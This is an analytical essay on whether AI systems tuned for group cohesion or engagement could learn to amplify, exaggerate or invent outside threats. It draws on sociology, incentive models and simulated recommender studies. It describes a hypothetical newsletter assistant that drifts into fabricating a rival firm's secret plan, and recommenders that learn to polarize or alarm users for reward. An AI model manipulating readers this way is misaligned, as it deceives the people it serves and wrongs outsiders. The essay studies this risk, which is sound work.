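# Could systems optimized for group cohesion or engagement learn to exaggerate or invent external threats?

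## The question and the terms it needs

People in a group tend to help one another more when they believe the group faces an outside threat. Sociologists have written about this tendency for more than a century, and critics have often accused political leaders of exploiting it. Software now shapes much of what people read about the world and each other. Developers tune some of that software to raise a number, such as the time people spend on a site or the share of employees who say they feel part of a team. If alarm raises that number, tuning could produce software that exaggerates or invents threats.

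Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to write its internal newsletter. Every Friday, employees rate from 1 to 5 how united they feel with their colleagues. The assistant sends different versions of each newsletter to different parts of the staff, and a training program then adjusts it to write more like the version whose readers gave the highest ratings. Most versions cover product launches and birthdays. One accurately mentions that a rival firm has been calling the company's customers, and its readers give an average rating of 3.9, compared with 3.7 for everyone else. The next week's versions say more about the rival. A month later, they say the rival is "coming for" the company. A month after that, the newsletter falsely reports a secret plan to drive the company out of business. The average rating has risen throughout, though nobody at the company asked the assistant to exaggerate or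 invent a threat.

The first step in this account has some experimental support. In *The effects of social vs. asocial threats on group cooperation* (Barclay and Benard, 2020), people played co-owners of a firm. They gave more to the common fund when told that failure meant losing to rival businesses than when told it meant running out of money. It is much less clear whether a trained system would take the later steps.

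### What the system raises, and what people fear

An objective is the quantity that developers train or tune a system to increase. In the newsletter case, it is the Friday average. The managers presumably wanted a staff that works well together, but they couldn't measure that directly, so they used a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. A proxy can track its target well for years and still stop tracking it once a system starts optimizing for the proxy.

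Three quantities recur in discussions of this problem and are easy to confuse. Cohesion is how much members of a group trust, help and stay with one another, as measured by surveys or behavior. Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, replies, shares, viewing time and return visits. Compliance is how far people follow instructions or requests from an authority or in a message. Someone can share a frightening post without feeling closer to their neighbors, or feel very close to them while ignoring an evacuation order. So a finding that fear raises one of these quantities is weak evidence about its effect on the other two.

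Even cohesion covers several things that can change separately. In *Calamities, Common Interests, Shared Identity*, Aksoy, Cabrales and colleagues (2021) reminded Europeans of the COVID-19 pandemic. The reminder increased altruism and reciprocity toward compatriots, and altruism toward citizens of other EU countries, but it did not increase trust. On that evidence, mentioning the pandemic would have raised the score of a system measured by gifts to fellow citizens, but not the score of one measured by a question about trust.

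The in-group is the group a person identifies with, and an out-group is one that the person sees as other. An external threat is a danger that group members believe comes from outside the group, whether from other people or from nature, so the term covers both real and imaginary dangers. In *Common‐Enemy Effects*, a review of the economic and other literature, De Jaegher (2021) describes the common-enemy effect as the increase in cooperation that comes from facing a common enemy, which may be nature, an individual or a group. Barclay and Benard call a hostile group a social threat and a drought or a disease an asocial one. This difference affects the harm that exaggeration does, as well as the psychology. A newsletter that overstates the risk of a flood wastes sandbags and loses some of its readers' trust, but one that overstates the malice of a rival firm also wrongs the people who work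 there.

### Amplifying, exaggerating, inventing

Amplifying a threat means showing existing content about it to more people. Exaggerating means making a real danger look larger than it is, and inventing means asserting a danger that does not exist. In the newsletter case, the assistant would be amplifying if it sent the whole staff a genuine article in which the rival's chief executive mocks the company. It would be exaggerating if the rival had opened one office nearby and the assistant announced an invasion of the region. The secret plan is an example of invention.

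These have different mechanisms, but public arguments about algorithms often conflate them, usually by treating evidence of amplification as evidence for the rest. A system that only ranks posts can amplify without ever producing a false sentence, because people wrote every post it handles. If a study shows that a ranking system moves hostile posts up the feed, it shows how the system selects among existing posts, not whether a language model with a similar objective would write hostile falsehoods of its own. Likewise, if a chatbot makes up an enemy when a researcher's prompt pushes it to, that isn't evidence about what feeds do.

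Exaggeration is the hardest of these to establish because it requires knowing how large the danger really is. In a laboratory game, the experimenters set the true danger and can subtract it from what the players announce. Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom have such a baseline. Barclay and Benard remark that accusations of threat manipulation against politicians are hard to substantiate, and anyone auditing a news feed during a war would face the same difficulty.

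The remedies also differ. Fact-checking can catch inventions and some exaggerations, but it would find nothing false in a feed that shows a person forty true stories about burglary in a week, even though that person may come to badly overestimate the local burglary rate. The distinction therefore concerns what the system does, not what the audience ends up believing, because pure amplification can leave people as wrong as a lie would.

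### Four links

For a system to end up raising false alarms because of its objective, four things have to hold at once.

1. Perceived threat must raise the measured quantity. What counts is the number that enters training. If the Friday question asked about workload instead of unity, news of the rival might well lower the score.

2. The system must be able to raise perceived threat. A tool that books meeting rooms has no way to do this. A feed can do it by ordering posts, and a language model can do it by writing. The audience also has to believe what it reads, which after a few false alarms it may not.

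3. Training must credit the system for doing so. Credit is easy to assign when a click follows a headline within seconds. It is hard to assign when a company surveys its staff once a year and a thousand messages have gone out in between, because the training signal then says almost nothing about which message helped. On this link, at least, engagement looks like the more dangerous objective, since platforms measure it constantly and person by person. Cohesion scores tend to be slow and coarse.

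4. Nothing in the objective may charge the system enough for falsehood or for harm to outsiders. "Enough" carries the weight here. A small penalty for inaccuracy, set against a large gain from alarm, leaves alarm as the better bet. Harm to outsiders is easy to leave out altogether, because the rival's employees do not fill in the Friday survey. *The Conflict–Cohesion Hypothesis* (2011), a review of the sociological research, lists stereotyping of the out-group among the effects of conflict between groups, next to emotional bonds and self-sacrifice within them. A cohesion score picks up the bonds and misses the stereotypes.

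If any one of these conditions fails, the worry doesn't apply to that system. The conditions also require quite different evidence. Psychologists and political scientists have studied how groups respond to threats, while what training rewards is a question for people who build and audit software. How large a penalty has to be is partly a calculation, which a formal model of incentives can make exact.

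An accurate warning about the rival raises the Friday average in the same way, and a company whose customers are leaving probably should tell its staff. But the average doesn't measure accuracy, so a true warning and a false one earn the same credit if they have the same effect on readers.

### Selection without intention

The assistant could learn to exaggerate or invent threats without working out that fear unites people and deciding to frighten them, though a capable language model might reason that way. A much cruder program could do it with ten newsletter templates. Each week it deletes the template with the lowest score, copies the one with the highest and changes a few words in the copy at random. The program has no model of employees or rivals, and nothing in it corresponds to a plan. If templates that mention the rival score a little higher on average, they will soon fill most of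 the ten slots. If stronger wording scores higher again, the wording will get stronger. At some point a random change will make a true sentence false, and the program will still keep or delete that template based only on its score.

The same pattern occurs in animals. Barclay and Benard count false alarm calls by non-human animals among the ways of manipulating a group's sense of danger, and natural selection can favor such a call even if the caller doesn't understand why it works. In *Who Cries Wolf, and When?* (2013), which reports their earlier experiments on people, they take no position on the psychology behind the manipulation they observed, and they include unconscious overestimates of a threat among its possible methods. They also take no position on why people cooperate under threat. It could be a rational choice or a product of reinforcement or evolution, and the incentive to exaggerate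 the threat is the same in each case.

An investigator who finds no motive in a system has not ruled out that it exaggerates or invents threats. Intention still matters for blame, and it may also matter for what happens next, since a model that has worked out the general strategy could apply it in settings where nobody trained it to.

### From Simmel to Coser

In *Perceived Level of Threat and Cooperation*, Weisel and Zultan (2021) trace the idea behind the first link to the American sociologist William Graham Sumner, who wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what makes peace inside." The German sociologist Georg Simmel gave the first systematic account in a chapter on conflict in his *Soziologie* of 1908, though an English version of the argument had appeared in 1904.

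In *The Sociology of Conflict*, written more than a century ago, Simmel argues that peace lets group members who dislike each other live side by side without settling anything, because each can go his own way. A fight forces them under a single command, so they have to either put up with each other completely or part. Winning can therefore harm a group. Simmel's main example is Protestantism, which he says lost its inner unity wherever its opponent dropped out of the struggle, and split into liberal and orthodox camps. The Catholic Church, by contrast, drew a sense of unity from having heretics to oppose. He adds that it may be shrewd politics in many groups "to provide for enemies" so that members stay conscious of their unity, which is very nearly the newsletter's strategy.

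Simmel also thought that a standing threat binds a group more lastingly than open war. His example is the Achaean League, an alliance of Greek cities surrounded by enemies who were busy elsewhere for the time being, so the danger was always present but kept being postponed. This is worrying if a system benefits from alarm, because readers can never check a danger that never arrives.

Simmel knew that the effect could reverse. He wrote that a crisis in a family whose members are deeply unlike one another will either secure its unity for a long time or destroy it for good. The sociologist Lewis Coser turned this caution into explicit conditions in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), which grew out of his doctoral dissertation on Simmel's chapter on conflict.

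Later writers tend to omit Coser's conditions. According to Levy's summary in *Domestic Politics and War*, outside conflict strengthens a group only if the group already has some minimum of cohesion and its members generally see the threat as a threat to all of them. Otherwise the conflict spreads within the group and breaks it up. In the newsletter example, if the company is still bitter about last year's layoffs, stories about the rival might lower the Friday score, and training would then steer the assistant away from them. If morale is reasonable and the rival endangers only the sales department, the assistant would score higher by describing the danger as a threat to everyone. Coser's second condition thus suggests that a system might exaggerate a danger by overstating how many people it affects.

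*The Functions of Social Conflict* (Coser, 1956) also argues that groups in continued struggle tolerate little dissent, and that their internal quarrels tend to end in splits or in dissenters being forced out. A survey of the remaining members would record this as a rise in cohesion. Coser also distinguishes realistic conflict, in which people want something specific from an opponent, from nonrealistic conflict, which serves to release tension and can be directed at any suitable target. In nonrealistic conflict, an invented enemy can therefore serve the same purpose as a real one.

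Early research on how often this happens gave mixed answers. *Conflict and Cohesion* (Stein, 1976) reviewed studies from sociology, anthropology, psychology and political science and concluded that the hypothesis that outside conflict unites a group is "not uniformly true", because the effect depends on several other variables. About a decade later, Levy complained that many statistical studies of war cited Coser but ignored his conditions. He argued that if too much prior division reverses the effect, researchers must specify the level of division at which this happens before they can test the hypothesis.

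## When an objective rewards raising alarm

Suppose the newsletter assistant can choose between two versions of a story about the rival firm. The honest version earns h points in training. The exaggerated version earns g points, but readers find out with probability p, and the assistant then loses L points. On average the exaggerated version earns g − pL, so exaggeration pays when

g − pL > h.

Let h = 3, g = 6 and L = 10. Exaggerating gains 3 points but risks 10, so it breaks even at p = 0.3. If readers catch one exaggeration in five, the exaggerated version averages 6 − 2 = 4 points, compared with 3 for the honest version, but if they catch one in two, it averages only 1. L can represent lost attention. Staff who catch the newsletter lying may ignore it for a while, and at 3 points per weekly issue, a loss of 10 equals a little over three weeks of being ignored.

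The loss affects training only if it is included in the score. Suppose the training program records Friday's rating and the truth comes out a month later. The company suffers the loss, but the program has only compared 6 with 3, so exaggeration scores higher however likely exposure is and however large L is. If some exaggerations are exposed before scoring ends and others after, only the early exposures count toward p. For example, if readers eventually catch 60% of exaggerations but only a third of those in time, the effective p is 0.2, and exaggeration again scores higher on average. Training would have the same effective p if readers caught only 20% of exaggerations but caught them all in time.

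### Planning two posts ahead

That model assumes that posts don't change the people who see them. A feed shows people one post after another, and the first can change how they respond to the second. Suppose a calm user clicks an ordinary post with probability 0.12 and an alarming one with probability 0.10. Seeing an alarming post makes the user alarmed, whether or not they click it. An alarmed user clicks alarming posts with probability 0.30 and ordinary ones with probability 0.05. If the feed shows two posts, there are four possible sequences.

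| Sequence | First click | Second click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ordinary | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary, alarming | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Alarming, ordinary | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Alarming, alarming | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A system that looks one step ahead shows the ordinary post, because it expects 0.12 clicks from that post and 0.10 from the alarming one. The user stays calm, so it makes the same choice again, for a total of 0.24 expected clicks. A system that plans both steps shows two alarming posts, both of which could be true, and expects 0.40 clicks. It loses 0.02 of a click on the first post and gains 0.18 on the second. The gain is nine times the loss, so this plan still scores higher as long as the system weights the second click at more than a ninth of the first.

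The one-step system can also do harm. It has no incentive to alarm a calm user, but if a real attack or a friend's message has already alarmed the user, it compares click rates of 0.30 and 0.05 and shows alarming posts from then on. Rankers also commonly show some posts at random to learn what users like, and in this example every alarming post shown to a calm user alarms them. If calm users clicked alarming posts at a rate of 0.13 instead of 0.10, the one-step system would show those posts from the beginning, so planning makes a difference only when alarming posts get fewer clicks at first.

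### Perceived threat as a means to reward

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams to find such incentives before anyone knows the numbers. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward and circles for everything else of interest. An arrow means one thing directly affects another. In a diagram of a feed, one arrow runs from the choice of post to the user's perceived threat, and another from perceived threat to clicks.

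Everitt and colleagues say that a system has an instrumental control incentive on perceived threat if its influence on that variable matters to its reward. Their exact definition uses the idea of an optimal policy, which here is a rule for choosing posts that earns the most reward possible. Suppose the post stayed the same but perceived threat took the value it would have had under some other post. The incentive exists if this would change the expected reward under every optimal policy. They prove that a diagram permits such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward. One of their examples is a recommender rewarded for clicks. They suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the recommender may get more clicks by showing posts that induce strong emotions.

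A system has a control incentive on a variable only if its decisions can affect that variable and the variable affects its objective. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues describe a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects test results, so the lecturer has a control incentive on attendance. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer can't influence it, so there is no control incentive on it. Similarly, even if frightened employees would book more meeting rooms, a room-booking tool has no control incentive on perceived threat because it can't change how threatened they feel.

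The designer's choice of reward determines whether causing alarm can increase that reward. If training counts only clicks on the current post, the system can be rewarded for a headline that alarms people into clicking, but not for alarm that lingers and affects whether they click on the next post.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram can't show how strong an incentive is. It doesn't show the direction either, since if alarm drove users away, the same arrows would describe an incentive to keep them calm. Their definition of an incentive also leaves out side effects. For example, a feed that shows the newest posts first will frighten people during a week of riots, but it has no incentive to do so because it has no reward to maximize.

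### Rankers, planners and generators

A ranker can only amplify existing posts, so it can't spread anything more alarming than the most alarming post available. It usually chooses posts by predicting the user's next response, and the risk that a post will be exposed as false has little effect on that choice. The embarrassment falls mostly on the post's author, so L in the ranker's own score may be close to zero unless the platform deliberately adds a penalty.

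A planner may have the same posts to choose from, but it also assigns a value to the state in which a post leaves the user. It can therefore show a post that does worse now because it predicts more reward later. Of the three, only the planner would open with the alarming post in the feed example. But a planner is also more likely to detect a delayed loss of trust, which a ranker that only predicts the next click misses.

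A ranker has few threats to show on a quiet day, but a generator writes the message itself and can make one up. It can also lower p by choosing claims that are hard to check. For example, if it claims that a rival firm has a secret plan, the plan's failure to appear doesn't prove the claim false.

A generator can also choose how much to exaggerate. Let x run from 0 for an honest message to 1 for the full exaggeration of the first example, so that the message earns 3 + 3x points. Suppose readers catch exaggerations with probability 0.6x², so they nearly always miss small ones. With L = 10, the average score is 3 + 3x − 6x². The full exaggeration averages 0 points, compared with 3 for honesty, and a designer who tested only that case would conclude that the penalty works. But the best choice is x = 0.25, which averages about 3.4. If the risk of exposure rose in proportion to x instead, as 0.6x,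 the average would be 3 − 3x and honesty would be best. The penalty therefore makes honesty the best choice only if small exaggerations, as well as large ones, carry enough risk of exposure.

The three types can overlap. A chatbot trained on ratings of single replies is a generator that doesn't plan beyond the next rating. If its developers trained it on return visits, it would be both a generator and a planner, and it could write alarming messages that bring users back later. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained language models actually do this.

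### Simulated users, 2020 to 2022

Researchers first tested the worry about planning on simulated users. They built each simulation so that recommendations could change the users. The experiments can therefore show whether an algorithm will find and use this effect, but not how strong it is in real people.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied systems that their designers meant to be short-sighted. A "distributional shift" is a change in the data a system receives. It is "auto-induced" when the system's own behavior causes it, for example by changing its users. They call an incentive present if some behavior would raise performance, and hidden if the training method wouldn't find that behavior even with unlimited experience. By this definition, the one-step feed has a hidden incentive to alarm its users.

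Krueger and colleagues' simplest test with rewards was a game in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round, so a program trained only on the current round should refuse to cooperate. With ordinary training, the programs did refuse. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many programs learn side by side and copies of the best 20% regularly replace the worst 20%. In large populations, many programs cooperated, although each still learned only from its current reward. A program that cooperated in the last round tends to score higher in this one, and the selection step copies the highest scorers.

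The program with ten newsletter templates works in much the same way. If each template keeps the same readers from week to week, a template that alarmed its readers last Friday may outscore the others this Friday. Selection could then favor alarm that raises a template's score in a later week, even though each score covers only the current week.

They also found a failure that involved no selection step. A standard learning algorithm, set to maximize only the current round's points, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Its current and previous moves were usually the same, so it attributed points earned by its previous cooperation to its current cooperation. Something similar could happen in the feed example if the ranker keeps one average click rate for each kind of post and ignores the user's state. If it has mostly shown alarming posts, most of its users are alarmed,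 so alarming posts average close to 0.30 and it keeps showing them. If it has mostly shown ordinary posts, those average 0.12 against 0.10 for alarming posts, so it keeps showing ordinary ones. An alarmist feed could therefore persist mainly because it started that way.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in that type of article, and users became more or less loyal depending on how well the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Below that level, population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training, so testing a weak version first could miss the problem. One remedy was to rotate the programs among copies of the environment so that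 none could benefit later from its own actions. This worked in the simple games but failed in the news simulation.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes an experiment closer to the subject of outside threats. Its recommender used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward for clicks. The simulation was set up so that users who saw posts from the opposing side became more likely to click posts from their own.

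The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For left-leaning users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts to identify the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked. It spent the second half showing left-wing posts, which the users now liked more than before. Right-leaning users got the reverse, and the centrist user, whom the recommender had no way to polarize, got suitable posts throughout. The same phases appeared with simulated users who were not in the training data. The simulation did not include fear, but the recommender used exposure to an out-group to strengthen users' attachment to their own side.

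Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. They define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Researchers can build such a world in a simulation, but not on a live platform.

A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar total reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their algorithm settled on tampering in repeated training runs, even though a mostly harmless policy did about as well. But the similar rewards also suggest that tampering added little reward there, so even a modest penalty for it might have changed the result. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their environment as highly abstracted and the polarization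 rule as greatly simplified.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared a system that plans ahead with a short-sighted one that looks only one step ahead. Their simulated users behaved more predictably when they held certain preferences, which made them easier to engage. The planner reached an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for the short-sighted system, by pushing users strongly toward one of those preferences. Judged by the preferences users started with, their eventual choices scored −0.08 under the planner and 1.99 under the short-sighted system. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, though less far, so looking only one step ahead reduced the problem without removing it. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setup in which a planner would act on the incentive to shift preferences,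 and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### Longer horizons can cut both ways

Several of the same researchers later worked out when planning ahead makes things worse, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). They describe a user, Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy post at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the total of his ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him if it looks more than two steps ahead. The feed example has the same structure, but the initial loss is much smaller.

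They prove a result for a simple class of cases in which the user has two possible states and can't return from the second to the first. If the long-run average reward in the second state is higher than the best available without the change, a system with a long enough horizon has an incentive to cause it. The feed meets this condition if alarm is permanent, since its average reward is 0.30 after the change and at best 0.12 without it.

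But a longer horizon can also remove an incentive. In their example, clickbait earns a click now but makes users lose trust in the recommendations, so a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses it and one that looks further doesn't. They note that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The feed example can show both effects. Suppose users leave for good after their second alarming post. A system that always plans two posts ahead still starts with an alarming post. For a system that plans three ahead, the best plan is an ordinary post followed by two alarming ones (0.52 expected clicks). If it makes a new plan after every post, it never shows an alarming one, because each new plan starts with an ordinary post. But if scoring ends at a fixed post, the system will show alarming posts in the last two positions, because the clicks lost when users leave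 are no longer counted.

*Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) partly supports this account, though its result also comes from a model. In that model, a recommender that never recommends harmful content still changes users' interests, and maximizing clicks alone can leave users more inclined to seek out harmful content by themselves.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment, unrelated to threats, on a short-video platform that sent users reminders to go to sleep. Late-night engagement rose by 14.75%, and overall use by 2.18%. The reminders came from outside the recommender, but retraining on the changed behavior reinforced it, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment ended. A short-sighted ranker would respond to an outside alarm in the same way. None of these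 studies observed a deployed recommender learning to alarm people for a later gain.

### Do deployed recommenders plan?

Most recommenders seem to be optimized for short-term results. Kasirzadeh and Evans pointed out that Facebook and other large platforms had begun to use reinforcement learning, but using it doesn't have to mean planning ahead. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, write that developers typically optimize recommenders for immediate feedback such as clicks. They say that two deployed systems that use reinforcement learning, OneRec and OxygenREC, learn to agree with the scores of a separate ranking model and don't optimize long-term reward. They list sparse feedback, uncertainty about what to reward and the difficulty of testing a new policy on old data among the obstacles to real planning. They tested their own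 planner only offline, on a public music dataset. *RecoMind* (2025), which proposes a way to switch to reinforcement learning, describes the switch as costly, risky and resource-intensive.

The Chinese video app Kuaishou is an exception. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a deployed system that learns to shorten the time before users open the app again. After about 100 days, users in the test group were opening the app 0.45% more often than those in the comparison group, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The system sets eight weights that determine how much predicted watch time, likes, comments and other responses count in ranking videos. It could in principle learn that some users come back sooner when comments count for more, and heated videos might rise in the ranking as a result. But adjusting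 these weights is a much less precise way to promote frightening videos than selecting them directly.

A system can plan ahead and still undercount losses that arrive late. Kuaishou's system, for example, counts each session at 95% of the one before. In the newsletter example, that discount would reduce the weight of a loss ten sessions away to about 60%. With p = 0.5, exaggeration would bring a clear net loss if exposure were prompt, but a slight net gain if exposure came ten sessions later.

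### When the incentive disappears

The one-step model assumes that every exaggeration carries the same risk, that the full loss enters the score, and that readers don't get used to alarm. If they do, g falls. With p = 0.1 and L = 10, the assistant no longer gains by exaggerating once g drops to 4. A larger penalty also discourages exaggeration, but it has to grow as detection gets worse. If readers catch only one exaggeration in ten, L has to be 30 for the assistant to break even.

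In the feed example, the incentive to start an alarm disappears if alarmed users click alarming posts at a rate below 0.14, or if an alarming post alarms fewer than one user in nine, even assuming that the system can tell which ones. Departures remove the incentive only if more than about 53% of users quit after the first alarming post. If half quit, starting an alarm still yields 0.25 expected clicks, against 0.24 for not starting one. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) reports attrition close to 50% among centrist users in a simulation where a recommender gained by pushing beliefs to the extremes, and the recommender still used that strategy. A score that counted returning users, as Kuaishou's does, would penalize those departures more heavily than a score that counts clicks.

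Designers can also cut the path in the diagram, for instance by rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would have received from the user's original self. If frightened readers don't produce a higher score (g is no greater than h), a system gains nothing by exaggerating, even when nobody checks.

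## Shared threats and paid exaggeration in group experiments

Researchers can test whether frightened people produce a higher cohesion score. The best-known attempt is the 1954 Robbers Cave study, in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a summer camp for 22 boys at the Oklahoma state park of that name. The boys were 11 or 12 and didn't know each other. According to Simply Psychology's *Robbers Cave Experiment*, they were all white, middle-class and Protestant, and lived with both parents.

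*Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* describes two groups of boys that formed separately and then met under competitive conditions that frustrated both. The boys began to stereotype the other group and eventually avoided it even during pleasant activities. Tension fell when the staff introduced superordinate goals, which both groups wanted and neither could reach alone, such as getting the camp's water running again. Simply Psychology adds that the staff blamed the failed supply on "vandals", so the reconciliation included an outside enemy as well as a shared goal. Sherif credited the goals, but the water episode can't show whether the shared goal or the outside enemy reduced the tension.

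The psychologist Gina Perry later interviewed participants and staff. In *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014), she reports that staff inflated one team's scores to sharpen the rivalry, and let one group, the Eagles, win the contest because they feared that homesick boys would leave if they lost. Sherif had tried a similar experiment in New York State a year earlier, but it failed. When the winners of a game there praised their opponents' sportsmanship, a senior counsellor called them "soft". With time running out, staff pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. According to Neatorama's *A Real-life Lord of the Flies* (2018), the boys instead helped put it back up and began to suspect the counsellors, and one boy suggested that the adults just wanted to see how they would react.

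Perry cites an earlier critic, Michael Billig, who argued that these experiments involved three groups, because the staff were a group too. On that view, the boys in New York may have united against the staff, who had tried to invent a common enemy for them. They could do this because they lived alongside the staff and could watch them, whereas a newsletter's readers can seldom watch the people who write it.

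### Floods and enemies

De Jaegher's survey sorts the game-theoretic work on common enemies into several strands. In some models, a threat makes each person's effort more critical, as when a dike holds only if everyone brings sandbags. Others describe players forming a coalition against a rival, or formalize the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Another strand consists of experiments on how people behave in groups.

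These accounts leave unclear whether the enemy has to be able to think. In *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*, De Jaegher and Hoyer argue that a thinking enemy can make cooperation stable where a natural danger would not. Suppose two villages each decide whether to build a wall at a cost of 10. Against a flood, each wall is worth 6 to each village, whoever builds it. If both build, each gains 12 − 10 = 2. A village that builds nothing while its neighbor builds gains 6, and one that builds alone loses 4. Not building is better whatever the neighbor does, so neither builds.

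If the threat is raiders who attack wherever the defense is weakest, rather than a flood, one wall is worth nothing because the raiders go around it. Two walls are still worth 12 to each village. A village whose neighbor builds now gains 2 if it builds and nothing if it doesn't, so once both have started, neither has a reason to stop. But a village that builds alone loses 10, so the raiders make cooperation possible but don't guarantee that it starts.

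In *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016), the attacker's intelligence matters only if the defenders move first, the attacker can see their moves, and the attacker can't commit to striking at random. Even then, the effect on joint defense depends on the numbers in the game. Still, the model suggests that a system could exaggerate a threat without overstating the size of the danger. It could describe bad luck as an attack, which would change what people think their own effort is worth.

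People also respond to impersonal dangers. *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation* reports an experiment in which 105 people, in groups of three, decided how much to give to a common fund while facing the threat of electric shocks. They free-rode less than they did without the threat.

### Cooperation after war

The danger in these studies was mild or imaginary. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalyzed data from 16 studies of people who had lived through real wars, in places such as Sierra Leone, Uganda and Nepal. It combined measures such as club membership, community leadership, voting, trust and behavior in games into one index. People exposed to more violence scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher than people exposed to less, which is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect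 did not appear to fade over the years.

The average combines very different results for insiders and outsiders. In games with members of their own village, class or ethnic group, people exposed to war were more generous and cooperative by about a quarter of a standard deviation. With outsiders the difference was 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance, though only four estimates covered outsiders. In one study of young street soccer players in Sierra Leone, those who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and they received more yellow and red cards.

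Trust hardly changed, just as when Aksoy and colleagues reminded Europeans of the pandemic. In Tajikistan, where the civil war often set neighbors against each other, trust fell, most steeply where the opposing sides lived side by side. This fits Coser's condition that a group needs some cohesion to begin with.

All the studies compared individuals within a society, and no one can observe the same society without its war, so these numbers don't measure the effect of an external threat on a nation. War may not even be necessary for the change, since Bauer and colleagues found that victims of ordinary crime changed in much the same way. The people in these studies had also been attacked or had lost relatives, and a sentence about a rival firm would presumably have much less effect.

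### Divided groups

A common threat may also change how people sort others into groups, a step that comes before generosity. Flade, Klar and Imhoff (2019) tested this in *Unite against*, with four studies of between 101 and 183 people in the United States, Germany and Israel. Participants saw a series of speakers, each paired with a statement, and later had to remember who had said what. Flade explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that wrong guesses can show how participants sorted the speakers. If a participant usually credits an Arab speaker's remark to another Arab speaker and rarely to a Jewish one, the participant has been sorting the speakers by group.

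Participants made fewer of these within-group mistakes when the speakers talked about a common threat, such as terrorism or disease, than when they talked about daily life. This held for Black and White Americans, for men and women, and for Jewish and Arab Israelis. The effect didn't require the speakers to like each other or work together. But the experiments measured a pattern of memory errors, and people who briefly stop sorting others by group may not become more willing to help them.

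Evidence from American politics points the other way. In *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis*, Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats and had each read a news article about ancient drawings found in South Africa, Fourth of July celebrations, or a threat to the United States from Russia, Iran and China. Participants then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had a college education, with extra pay for accuracy. Next they saw an estimate about 50 points away from their own, supposedly from a member of the other party but really from a bot, and could revise their answer.

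If a common enemy unites people, those who had read about one should have moved further toward the bot. Democrats showed no significant change, and Republicans who had read about the enemy moved significantly less than those who had read about the drawings. The Fourth of July article had no such effect, so a reminder of being American wasn't enough to cause it. In a survey afterwards, Republicans who had read about the enemy identified more strongly as American but no more with Democrats. Democrats who had read about it identified less strongly as American.

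The experiment was still running when US forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani on January 3, 2020, and many people feared a war. In this second test, Republicans who took part after that date were even less influenced by the supposed Democrat, whichever article they had read. Jahani and colleagues suggest that in a badly divided country, people may see their domestic opponents as sympathetic to the foreign enemy. They note that prominent Republicans at the time accused Democrats of mourning the general.

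The experiment has weak points. Immigration is a partisan subject, and the bot's answer was so far off that people could have ignored it without being hostile. The main comparison among Republicans included only 314 people. A clear result in one party and an unclear one in the other doesn't establish that the parties differ. The comparison before and after the killing is weaker still, because the people who signed up in January may have differed from those who signed up in October.

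Even so, differences in design may help explain why Flade and colleagues found boundaries fading while Jahani and colleagues found one hardening. Flade's participants watched members of both groups discuss the threat, so they could see that both sides worried about it. The Republicans in Jahani's study met a lone Democrat who had said nothing about Iran. Suspicion may also matter, because partisans may well suspect each other of siding with a foreign power, while people don't usually suspect the opposite sex of being in league with terrorists.

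Research on disasters also finds that a common threat can increase or reduce cooperation between groups. Miao, Liu and colleagues found in *Perceived Resource Scarcity Moderates the Effect of a Common Threat on Intergroup Cooperation* that pandemics and earthquakes increased cooperation when people thought resources were plentiful. In three further studies with 840 people, reported in *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity*, the same team found that describing a crisis as a threat to safety promoted cooperation and describing it as a threat to resources hampered it. A language model writing about a crisis has to choose some such description, so it can affect cooperation without changing any facts.

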